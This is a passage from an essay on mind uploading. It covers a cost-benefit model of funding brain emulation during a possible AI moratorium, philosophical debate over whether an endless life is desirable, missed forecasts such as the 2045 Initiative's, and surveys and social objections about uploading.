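This is greatest when h = 1/T, which is when the moratorium's average length equals the time needed to build the uploads. The probability is then at most Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The memo uses 12 months for T and 0.3 months for Δ, which gives a maximum of 0.9 percent.

| Average length of moratorium | Chance it lasts 12 months | Chance that arriving 0.3 months sooner helps |
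|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

A very short moratorium would collapse before the uploads were ready, with or without the extra funding, and a very long one would give people time to build them without it. Since nobody could arrange the ideal length, the memo uses 0.3 percent in the rest of its calculation.

The mathematics is sound, but most of the inputs are guesses. The estimate of 0.3 months is based on the assumptions that all the emulation research done before AGI would save only a month or two afterwards, and that $100 million would account for 15 to 30 percent of that research. The author justifies the low figure by arguing that the field is too small to spend a large sum quickly, and that a mouse connectome completed today might omit molecules that later turn out to matter.

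The author then guesses a 10 percent chance that uploads would be useful in principle, and a 10 percent chance that the world would agree to a moratorium if they were. Another guess is that having uploads before the moratorium ended would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit of $100 million is therefore

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

This is a three-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The author concludes that the investment is probably not cost-effective, though a smaller one of $10 million might be, because the first few projects would do the most good per dollar.

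The memo treats the 0.8-day acceleration of AI as negligible, but it could outweigh the funding's benefit, which is also very small. If delaying AGI by a year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the harm from losing 0.8 days would exceed that benefit. People who support a moratorium probably think a year's delay would reduce the risk by much more than that. If so, they should oppose this funding on the memo's figures, not merely consider it poor value.

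### Is a moratorium so unlikely?

The 10 percent guess may be too low. Rapid progress in AI makes it less likely that uploads will arrive before AGI, but it also makes the danger easier to see. Byrnes writes that almost nobody cared about warnings until superintelligence seemed close, and that people have since become somewhat more willing to restrict the kind of AI they fear. Calls to slow AI development also grew in 2026, including from within the industry.

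A call to slow down falls far short of the worldwide halt of about a year that the model requires. If the chance of such a halt were 50 percent instead of 10 percent, the expected benefit would rise fivefold, to 15 in a million. The funding would then do more good than harm only if delaying AGI by a year reduced the risk by less than about 0.7 percentage points.

The date when a moratorium began would matter more. In setting T at 12 months, the memo assumes that AGI already exists and can help with the research. If governments stopped AI development before AGI existed, human researchers would have to do the work, and T might be 20 years. But early funding could also save much more time. The memo estimates that the field spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on emulation, so $100 million might bring uploads forward by a year. With T at 240 months and Δ at 12, the maximum chance that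 the funding helps is 1.8 percent, twice the memo's figure, which would require a moratorium with an average length of 20 years.

The moratorium would also have to cover brain-inspired AI. Byrnes warns that people developing alternatives to language models can present themselves as allies of those who want a pause, since both groups criticise language models. If governments restricted only large language models, investors might move their money to companies trying to extract the brain's algorithms, and emulation research would become more useful to those companies.

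## Would an endless life be worth having?

Even if an upload is conscious, is the same person as the original, and can keep running without limit, that person might come to regret having an endless life. Philosophers who argue about endless life have mostly had elixirs in mind, but their arguments apply to uploads too. Uploading also gives people options that no elixir would, such as editing their own minds.

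### What death takes away

In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things in life. One objection is that the dead don't suffer from missing anything. Nagel replies that people can have misfortunes they never notice. He imagines a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, and a custodian meets all his needs, but we pity him because he lost the life he could have had.

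Nagel thinks death is still a misfortune in old age. People call Keats's death in his twenties tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 natural, but that may be only because they are used to people living about 80 years. To the person living it, a life seems to have an open-ended future, and death takes away whatever good that future would have held.

Survival alone is worth nothing on this view. Nagel points out that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now and dying 20 years later without waking. A stored upload that nobody ever restarts is in the same position. A pause is different because someone who wakes after 300 years can continue their life, though their friends may have died and the language may have changed.

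Nagel's argument gives people a reason to want more life only if the extra years would be good, and it doesn't show that they always would be.

### Williams's dilemma

Bernard Williams accepted that death can be an evil but argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that living forever would be unbearable. He took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a court physician, tried an elixir of life on her. In Williams's telling, she is 342 years old but stopped aging at 42. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

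Williams explained Elina's decision by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire makes sense only if the person will go on living. For example, someone who wants to die may still want painkillers in the meantime. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up, gives a person a reason to stay alive. Williams thought Elina had run out of categorical desires because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

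Bernard Williams believed that anyone who lived long enough would face a dilemma. If their character stayed the same, they would eventually satisfy or lose interest in every desire that had kept them going. If their character kept changing, new desires could keep boredom away, but they might become so different that their earlier self would have no reason to want that future.

The worry about change applies even if the later person is still the same person. *The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A 20-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about 60 happy years but transform her personality, so that she would hate the sports she now likes and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse the treatment,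 even though the patient would survive.

An endless life could change a person much more slowly. Sophie-Grace Chappell argues that a person's projects overlap like the threads in a rope, so each stage of a life has reason to care about the next. Pereira and Timmerman object, citing Marya Schechtman's earlier point that people can lose who they are slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar objects that Williams's argument would also give small children no reason to grow up, since they share almost none of their adult selves' projects. A defender of Williams could answer that small children, unlike adults, have hardly any commitments to lose. But people also abandon many of their commitments between 20 and 80, and few wish they had died at 20.

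### Would the reasons to live run out?

John Martin Fischer, Williams's best-known critic on this subject, distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who has climbed Everest may never want to do it again, but most people who enjoy a good meal will enjoy another one later. Fischer thinks repeatable pleasures could make an endless life worth continuing if people spaced them out. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he compares this spacing to a farmer's crop rotation, an analogy he takes from Kierkegaard.

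Many projects also have no natural end. *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works. In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin say that new diseases will need cures and that writers will keep producing novels. They suspect that people who share Williams's view picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, which a reader would finish given enough time.

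Shelly Kagan argues that new books wouldn't keep an endless life worthwhile if they were no longer new in a way that mattered. After seeing billions of great paintings, a person might have nothing more to gain from painting. But that would be true only if the value of new experiences eventually reached zero. If each novel gave 1 percent less pleasure than the one before, every novel would still be worth reading, though an endless series would give only 100 times as much pleasure as the first novel. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also doubt that friendship works this way, since people don't value a friend as a supply of information that runs out.

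Williams could reply that pleasures alone don't give anyone a reason to live. A person might enjoy tonight's dinner and still not care whether they were alive tomorrow. Fischer answers with the example of a passenger on a long flight who has nothing to do but crosswords. The passenger is bored but doesn't want the plane to explode. Fischer concludes that even a life without projects could be better than death, unless severe boredom spoiled every pleasure.

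Nobody has lived for 300 years, so both sides are guessing about how people would react to it. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Gorman allows that a few people with unusual psychology might enjoy living forever, but argues that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The danger of that bet depends on whether the person can choose to stop living.

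### A life with no fixed end and a life that cannot end

Fischer adapts a choice from Nagel in which a healthy person decides every Monday whether to live another week or die painlessly in a few minutes. He says he would always choose the week, and that this is "equivalent to choosing to live forever". It isn't quite equivalent, because someone who chooses weekly can change their mind. The New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) describes an irreversible elixir that rules out suicide. Taking it would be far riskier than accepting another week.

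Many people want a longer life only under certain conditions. In *On Living Forever*, the philosopher Phillip Bricker (1985) wants to live even beyond an infinite series of years, but only if he keeps his wits and has a fair balance of pleasure over pain. A person can insist on such conditions only if they are able to end their life when the conditions are not met.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish two kinds of immortality, using Stephen Cave's terms. A medically immortal person doesn't age or fall ill but can still die in an accident, while a truly immortal person can't die at all. Elina was at most medically immortal, and only for as long as she took the elixir.

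| Objection | If the person can die | If the person cannot die |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to live run out | Applies, but the person can stop | Applies, with no escape |
| Character changes too much | Applies | Applies |
| Nothing is urgent | Weak, since time may run out | Applies to anything that can wait |
| Everything eventually happens again | Doesn't apply to a life that ends | Applies |
| A bad life may never end | Doesn't apply if the person is free to leave | Applies |

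Todd May and Martha Nussbaum argue that an endless life would lack urgency, because people pursue their work and relationships seriously when time is short. Someone who could always write a novel next century might never begin. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that a medically immortal person could not count on having another century. They cite an estimate that such a person would live 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. Even someone who couldn't die would have some deadlines, such as seeing the pyramids before they crumble or being present for a child's first steps.

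Aaron Smuts objects that in an infinite life people could achieve anything by persistence, just as a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce Shakespeare. The objection depends on the life being infinite, not merely very long. An upload that lasted a million years would still need talent, because random attempts would take too long. A monkey with 27 keys that made one attempt a second would need, on average, more than 10^21 years to type a particular phrase of 20 characters.

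Some popular attacks on immortality don't distinguish between a life that can't end and one that people can choose to end. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* calls immortal life "utterly devoid of meaning" and gives the example of Q, a *Star Trek* character who is bored because he can't die. His boredom is a reason to want the option to die, but not a reason to refuse a longer life. Even with that option, people may stay in a bad life because they fear death or hope that things will improve.

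### Boredom at a different speed

According to Mortality Matters' *What does it mean to be immortal?*, Fischer's book on immortality treats Ray Kurzweil's plans for non-biological life extension as medical immortality. This is right for uploads, since a danger that reached every copy could still destroy them. But if someone promptly replaced any copy that failed, three independent copies could keep a person going for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk of death would create little urgency. The need to earn money for electricity and hardware would probably create more.

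An upload's speed would also affect how soon it became bored. If hardware allowed an upload to run 1,000 times faster than a human, it would live through Elina's three centuries in less than four months. At one novel a week by its own clock, it would read 52,000 in a calendar year. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's point that new books will keep appearing is much less reassuring for such a reader, unless equally fast uploads are writing them. A bored upload could also pause for a century and wake to many things it hadn't seen.

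### Editing memory and boredom

An upload might try to remove boredom directly. Belshaw (2015) argues in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination* that boredom depends on a powerful memory. A person tires of *Hamlet* on the twentieth viewing partly because they remember the previous nineteen. Ordinary forgetting might therefore protect people from tedium, and an upload that gave itself a perfect memory would lose this protection. An upload that could delete chosen memories might experience every viewing as its first, though nobody yet knows how to find and remove one memory from a brain model.

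A person could delete the memory of a play with little loss, but deleting the memory of a skill or a marriage would destroy something that had taken years to build. Roy Perrett, whom Pereira and Timmerman discuss, thinks a life of continual forgetting would be meaningless even if it were never boring, because the person would keep losing their progress. Fischer's own examples make this a problem for him too, since he says friendship and love gain depth over time, which they can do only if the people involved remember each other.

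The upload could instead keep its memories and reduce its capacity for boredom, and might then enjoy the same puzzle for a million years. If Nagel is right about the contented infant, this satisfaction wouldn't make the life a good one. He also describes a man who is cheerful but unfortunate, because he wastes his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants. Boredom is unpleasant, but it prompts people to try something else. Without it, an upload might never notice that its life had become empty.

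A third possibility is to add new categorical desires. Cryonics (1991), a magazine about cryonic preservation, replied to Williams that people would change themselves, perhaps by uploading, and so needn't stagnate. But this makes the other half of his dilemma harder to avoid. Chappell's reply relied on old projects overlapping with new ones, and editing an uploaded mind could replace most of a person's desires overnight, much as McMahan's treatment does.

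Small edits spread over centuries would preserve the overlap, and the upload could approve each one in advance. Its approval afterwards would prove very little, because someone who had just acquired a love of golf would be glad of it. The upload could use a backup to undo the change, but once edited it might not want to. People already face a mild version of this problem when they take drugs that affect their mood. However, treating depression often helps someone return to what they cared about before, while these edits would give the upload something new to care about because it had tired of everything else.

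### Living several lives at once

May points out that mortal people have to give up some of the futures they imagine, as he did when he became a philosopher instead of a novelist. An upload could make a copy and pursue both careers, without waiting a century to start the second.

Each copy would still live only one of those lives. The philosopher could read the novelist's books but wouldn't remember writing them. Whether the original person had gained both careers depends on whether a person can continue as two people. Copying also wouldn't give either copy more reasons to live. If engineers could merge the copies' memories, boredom might come sooner. If ten copies each lived for 30 years and then merged, the resulting person would have 300 years of experience, about as much as Elina had when she gave up.

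### Life without a biological body

The pleasures Fischer considers repeatable include food, sex, music and walks beside a stream, and most of them involve the body. He and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it. An upload would need a virtual or robotic body to enjoy anything similar, and taste alone would not be enough, because water is especially pleasant to someone who is thirsty. Engineers who removed every discomfort might remove some of the pleasure too.

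Nagel's more general list of life's basic goods consists of perception, desire, activity and thought, all of which a conscious upload could have without a biological body. But he thinks a person's life can go badly in ways they don't experience, for example if their friends secretly despise them. By the same reasoning, an upload whose virtual friends were unconscious programs would be missing something important, however happy it felt. It could avoid this by keeping in touch with real people and working on problems outside its virtual world.

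### Being unable to leave

In the podcast episode *We Should Want Immortality* (2024), Fischer prefers a greatly extended life to true immortality because it leaves a way out. An upload might not have one. Elina could refuse the elixir, but an upload would need someone to delete every copy, including any that thieves had taken. An operator might refuse because the upload's work was profitable. A law that barred operators from deleting a customer's last backup would protect uploads from murder, but it would also trap those who wanted to die unless it made an exception for them.

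Fischer's reassurances about medical immortality assume that the person can choose to die. An upload without that choice would still die eventually, when its hardware failed, but even a few thousand years of unwanted life would be bad.

Backups create a further difficulty even if everyone respects the upload's wishes. Suppose a person decides to die after 5,000 years, and the operator later restores a backup made in year 1,000. The restored person still has plans and doesn't want to die. If the operator instead restored a backup from the final year, the restored person would wake up wanting to die and have to ask again.

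## Is it a mistake to treat death as an engineering problem?

Supporters of uploading treat death as an engineering problem because people die when physical damage stops their bodies from working, and engineers routinely prevent and repair physical damage. They also think that a person is a pattern of information in the brain, and information can outlast the material that holds it. Ralph Merkle used this idea to define death in *The Technical Feasibility of Cryonics* (1992), where he argued that people are finally dead only when the structures holding their memories and personality have decayed so far that no technology could ever recover them. By that standard, doctors often declare people dead too early.

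Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, calls brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death". He introduces the subject with a medical emergency in which a doctor suggests an untested procedure for an aneurysm that ordinary surgery can't reach. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* adds that deaths are a loss to everyone else, because civilisation advances by keeping its collective memory. It counts 57 million unique minds lost each year, or about 156,000 a day.

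In a survey of 2,657 neuroscientists, about 64 percent agreed with one half of this view, that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026, *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*). Only 35 percent agreed with the other half, that a human being is a set of functions that different physical materials could carry out. Just 1.39 percent of those invited responded, so the figures may not represent the field. Someone who accepts only the first claim can still treat death as an engineering problem, but would want engineers to repair the brain rather than copy it.

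### What can engineers measure?

Nobody knows how to measure whether a person has survived uploading, so engineers have to measure something else. Preservation researchers check whether they can trace connections between neurons, and modellers check whether a model's activity and behaviour match an animal's. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks standard criteria even for these comparisons. They want models tested on how they behave in a body and respond to controlled disturbances, as well as on how well they predict neural activity.

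Better tests would show how closely an upload matched the original brain. But they would give the same results whether the original person had woken up or had died and left a copy with the same memories, so they would not show which had happened.

A substitute measure can also become less reliable once people are paid to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a company promises that relatives will recognise the upload. Its engineers could use the dead person's letters and videos to correct the upload's voice and sense of humour. The relatives would be happier, but the engineers would not have recovered any more memories from the brain.

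Supporters can reply that medicine also relies on substitute measures. Doctors lower a patient's blood pressure because high pressure predicts strokes, and anaesthetists judge from indirect signs whether someone is unconscious. Patients reasonably accept both practices without waiting for a theory of consciousness.

Doctors can discover when a substitute measure has misled them. They once gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because those beats predicted sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a trial of two such drugs in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The researchers found the mistake by counting deaths. A trial of two uploading methods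 would have no equivalent count, because every working upload would report that it had survived.

How serious this problem is depends on what survival consists of. A memory test comes close to measuring what matters if the psychological view of identity is correct, but it measures something irrelevant if the biological view is. Engineers can't find out which view is correct by improving the test. The problem is also largely specific to uploading. A rejuvenation treatment would leave patients with their own brains and bodies, so researchers could find out whether it worked by counting how many were still alive.

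### The missed deadlines

An engineering project can be judged by its schedule. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to give people artificial bodies and eventually artificial brains. Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) reported that Itskov, then 32, was devoting "vast financial resources" to the work. ABC News' *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012) gives the project's timetable, and Singularity Weblog's *2045* gives a fuller version.

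| Target date | Milestone | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | A robotic copy of the human body, controlled from a distance through a brain-computer interface | People have moved robotic arms with brain implants, but not a whole artificial body |
| 2020–2025 | A robotic body that can house a transplanted human brain | Missed |
| 2025 | Robots that send sensations from all five senses to their operator | Missed |
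| 2035 | The first successful transfer of a personality | Not yet due |
| 2040–2050 | Bodies made of tiny robots, or of light | Not yet due |

The brain transplant is a long way off. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) reviews the closest procedure, transplanting a whole head. In 1970 the surgeon Robert White attached a monkey's head to another monkey's body. The animal lived for several hours, but White had cut the spinal cord, so the head could not control its new body. In 2026 the surgeon Sergio Canavero and colleagues in Moscow reported that three pigs had stood and walked unsteadily after surgeons cut and resealed their spinal cords. Grégoire Courtine, who studies spinal rehabilitation, said that no existing technology could make a head transplant work. Itskov's plan was harder still, because it called for keeping a brain alive inside a machine.

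The date of Ray Kurzweil's main forecast for uploading has not yet arrived. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for success. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expected microscopic robots to copy the contents of a living person's brain in the early 2040s. He had also predicted that reverse engineering the brain would help produce effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Developers have since built very capable AI, but mostly by training it on text and other data. His forecasts have been more accurate for AI than for the brain science that uploading needs.

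A technology that is slow to arrive may still be possible. In *Dmitry Itskov and the Avatar Quest* (2013), David Segal of The New York Times quoted Martine Rothblatt's view that Itskov's project was no wilder than liver and kidney transplants had seemed in the early 1960s. But surgeons had successfully transplanted a kidney between identical twins in 1954, so advocates of transplants in the early 1960s could point to living patients, whereas nobody has yet uploaded even a fly. Segal also quoted the geneticist George Church, who complained that the steps in Itskov's plan weren't connected and that it was "not a real road map".

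The missed milestones are better evidence about Itskov's planning than about uploading, because scan-and-copy doesn't require a brain transplant or a robot body. Hayworth makes a similar point about cryonics in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. He asks the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks not to confuse what the cryonics company Alcor offers with what might be possible if scientists and doctors began serious research.

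Some of the relevant technology has improved a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. The cost therefore halved about every five years between 1986 and 2025. At that rate, it would reach one dollar around 2060, three decades later than the project's own summary forecasts. The cost may fall faster than that, since software has only recently taken over much of the tracing, but the comparison also makes the field look more advanced than it is, because human neurons are much harder to trace.

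If mind uploading is delayed by 30 years, someone who is 70 now will probably die before it arrives, and it will be useless to them unless preservation works. The same is true of a late rejuvenation treatment, so the poor record of forecasts is a reason for caution about life extension in general.

### Does uploading repeat a religious hope?

Some critics think people believe the forecasts because uploading resembles what religions have promised. In *Technoimmortalization*, the philosopher and physician Raymond Tallis makes fun of the resemblance, remarking that atheists now hear a promise of salvation from science, which did so much to discredit religion's promise of it.

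*Virtual Immortality* (2021), a detailed history by the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger, connects the work of Moravec, Kurzweil and others to Enlightenment ideas of progress, Christian expectations about the end of history, and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's belief that evolution was heading towards a final "Omega Point". Krüger doesn't classify the movement as a religion. He also examines how its advocates sell the future, which he calls an "inexhaustible and very profitable resource".

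The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost her faith and was then drawn to Kurzweil's writing. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes how closely his promises matched the resurrection she had once expected. Some similarities are very specific. The third-century theologian Origen compared the body to a river, whose matter changes while its form remains, and Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

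A belief can have religious origins and still be true. Johannes Kepler looked for God's design in the movements of the planets, and astronomers still use the laws he found. Anyone who wants to refute the case for uploading has to show what is wrong with its arguments. Jaeger tries to do this when he accuses its supporters of mistaking an abstract description of the mind for the mind itself.

The history still helps us judge how much weight to give supporters' confidence. If people would find the promise attractive whether or not it was achievable, their enthusiasm is poor evidence that it is. Belief in a separable soul might also make uploading seem more plausible than it should. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, write that people instinctively separate mind from matter, and that many cultures have had rules about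 where souls may travel. A person might accept functionalism for reasons that depend on a soul, even though the theory itself doesn't require one.

Opponents' reasons need the same scrutiny. Laakasuo and colleagues mention that Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, openly appealed to his own disgust when he condemned uploading. Disgust is no better a reason to reject uploading than a longing for heaven is to believe in it. The desire to escape death also motivates cryonics and rejuvenation medicine, but the idea of a mind that can leave its body is much more closely tied to uploading.

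### What the public thinks

Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether disgust influences ordinary people's opinions of mind uploading. Across four studies, 952 people in the United States and Finland read about a scientist who uploads himself by gradual replacement, using tiny machines he takes into his body, and then rated how much they approved of what he had done.

People who cared more about moral purity disapproved more of mind uploading, as did people more easily disgusted by sexual matters. Science fiction fans were more favourable. In one study, it made no detectable difference whether the scientist in the story moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. But only 160 participants were split among the four stories, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

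These traits predict attitudes only weakly. In the last study, purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together explained about 9 percent of the variation in approval. People didn't find the procedure especially disgusting, rating it between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7 on average. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo said his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and still couldn't explain it.

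Laakasuo and colleagues' further conclusion, that people don't see uploading as suicide, is doubtful. They based it on a finding that people who condemned suicide were more likely to approve of uploading. But according to the paper's description of the questionnaire, higher scores meant greater *approval* of suicide, which would reverse the result. The link also disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' other moral views. A link between fear of death and approval of uploading remained through more of these adjustments, but it too became statistically insignificant after they added sexual disgust.

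A later survey of 1,007 people offers better evidence that uploading appeals to those who have no religious alternative. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports average approval of 4.58 out of 7 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were uncertain and 3.91 among believers. These figures fit better with the idea that uploading competes with religion than with the idea that it is a religious hope in technical language, which one might expect believers to like most. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 4, however, so believers and non-believers disagree only mildly. People who felt that their lives mattered more in the universe also approved less, though this accounted for under 4 percent of the variation.

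Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) studied the same 1,007 people in *The dark path to eternal life*. Those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, were more approving of a fictional scientist's choice to upload his mind. The researchers had expected psychopathy to predict approval too, but it didn't. They took the Machiavellianism finding as support for the fear that selfish people would adopt uploading disproportionately. But someone may approve of the scientist's choice without wanting to copy it.

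In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues asked 128 people to follow two uploaded characters through clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Participants saw staying connected to people they loved as the main benefit. Just over half wanted a physical body after uploading, and living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. Participants also feared a wider gap between privileged and disadvantaged people. The clips may have encouraged that fear, because *Upload* is set in a world where the rich can buy a digital afterlife.

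People can have such worries and still want others to be free to choose. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 249 Swiss adults. About 87 percent supported a right to choose cryopreservation if it met high medical standards, but only 20 percent reported active interest or an intention to sign up. Some of the authors work for cryopreservation organisations, and the survey didn't concern uploading.

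### Who would benefit?

The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the public should be suspicious of billionaires who promise immortality, space colonies and superintelligence. He says their "ideology of technological salvation" reduces every problem to a technical one, which suits people who sell technology. It also lets them present getting richer as a service to humanity.

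The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a related case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movements' visions of utopia help AI companies gather money and power while avoiding responsibility for harming people now. Their main target is AGI, so their evidence applies to uploading only indirectly. A defender of uploading could object that the seven movements disagree about a lot, and that a researcher can map fly brains without sharing any of their goals.

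Several of the social objections would apply to any treatment that greatly extended life, but uploading would change each of them.

| Objection | Any life extension | What uploading would add |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access | Rich people would probably get it first | Customers would have to keep paying for computers |
| Entrenched power | Owners and rulers could stay in place for centuries | They could also make copies of themselves |
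| Slower generational change | Older people would keep senior posts | Old backups could bring back outdated views |
| Neglect of present needs | Money might go to future treatments over current ones | Uploads would compete with other users for electricity and processors |

Unequal access could last for decades even if prices fell quickly. If the first human scan cost $100 billion and the price halved every two years, it would take about 40 years to reach $100,000. At 57 million deaths a year, about 2.3 billion people would die in that time. People could have their brains preserved until scanning prices fell, but most could not afford Nectome's initial preservation price of $250,000 either.

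A supporter can answer that withholding a treatment until everyone can afford it would save no one. Many medical treatments were expensive at first and became cheaper partly because rich patients bought them early. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that the market would make uploading cheap enough, or that governments should pay for it before basic healthcare.

Wealth could also become much more concentrated. A fortune that grows by 2 percent a year after its owner's expenses doubles about every 35 years. If each owner died after 35 years and left equal shares to two heirs, each heir would start with about as much as the previous owner did. An owner who never died would have about 1,000 times the original fortune after 350 years. Governments could prevent this by taxing wealth, unless its owners had gained enough power to stop them.

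Ideas may also change faster when influential people die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after eminent life scientists died prematurely, their collaborators published less in the affected fields, while researchers who had never worked with them published markedly more. Jaeger asks in *Flux* whether people should make space for those who come after them. But institutions can make space through retirement rules and term limits, without anyone having to die. Those rules would need to treat all copies of one person as the same candidate, or an upload could leave a post and have its copy apply for it.

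Nick Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) is a reply to people who think death has social benefits. In the story, a dragon demands thousands of human victims every day. The kingdom organises trains to deliver them, and wise men explain that being eaten is natural and gives life meaning. When engineers eventually build a missile and kill the dragon, the king realises that many people died because his country had not started sooner.

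The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom's moral is that people should try to extend healthy life. The fable is persuasive against anyone who defends death only because it is familiar. It supports uploading less well, because everyone in the kingdom can see that the dragon is dead and that the people it would have eaten are still alive, whereas destructive uploading might kill people and replace them with copies.

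Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so the objection that uploading draws attention from present needs is weak for now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the total is probably no more than 5,000, even counting people who do related work on neuroscience, hardware and software. Some of that work could also help patients, since researchers could test treatments for brain disorders on a good model of the brain.

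The charge would be much stronger if people started running uploads at today's estimated prices. Running one upload for a year would cost $350 million. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that its most effective programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money could save about 70,000 lives if those programmes could use it equally well.
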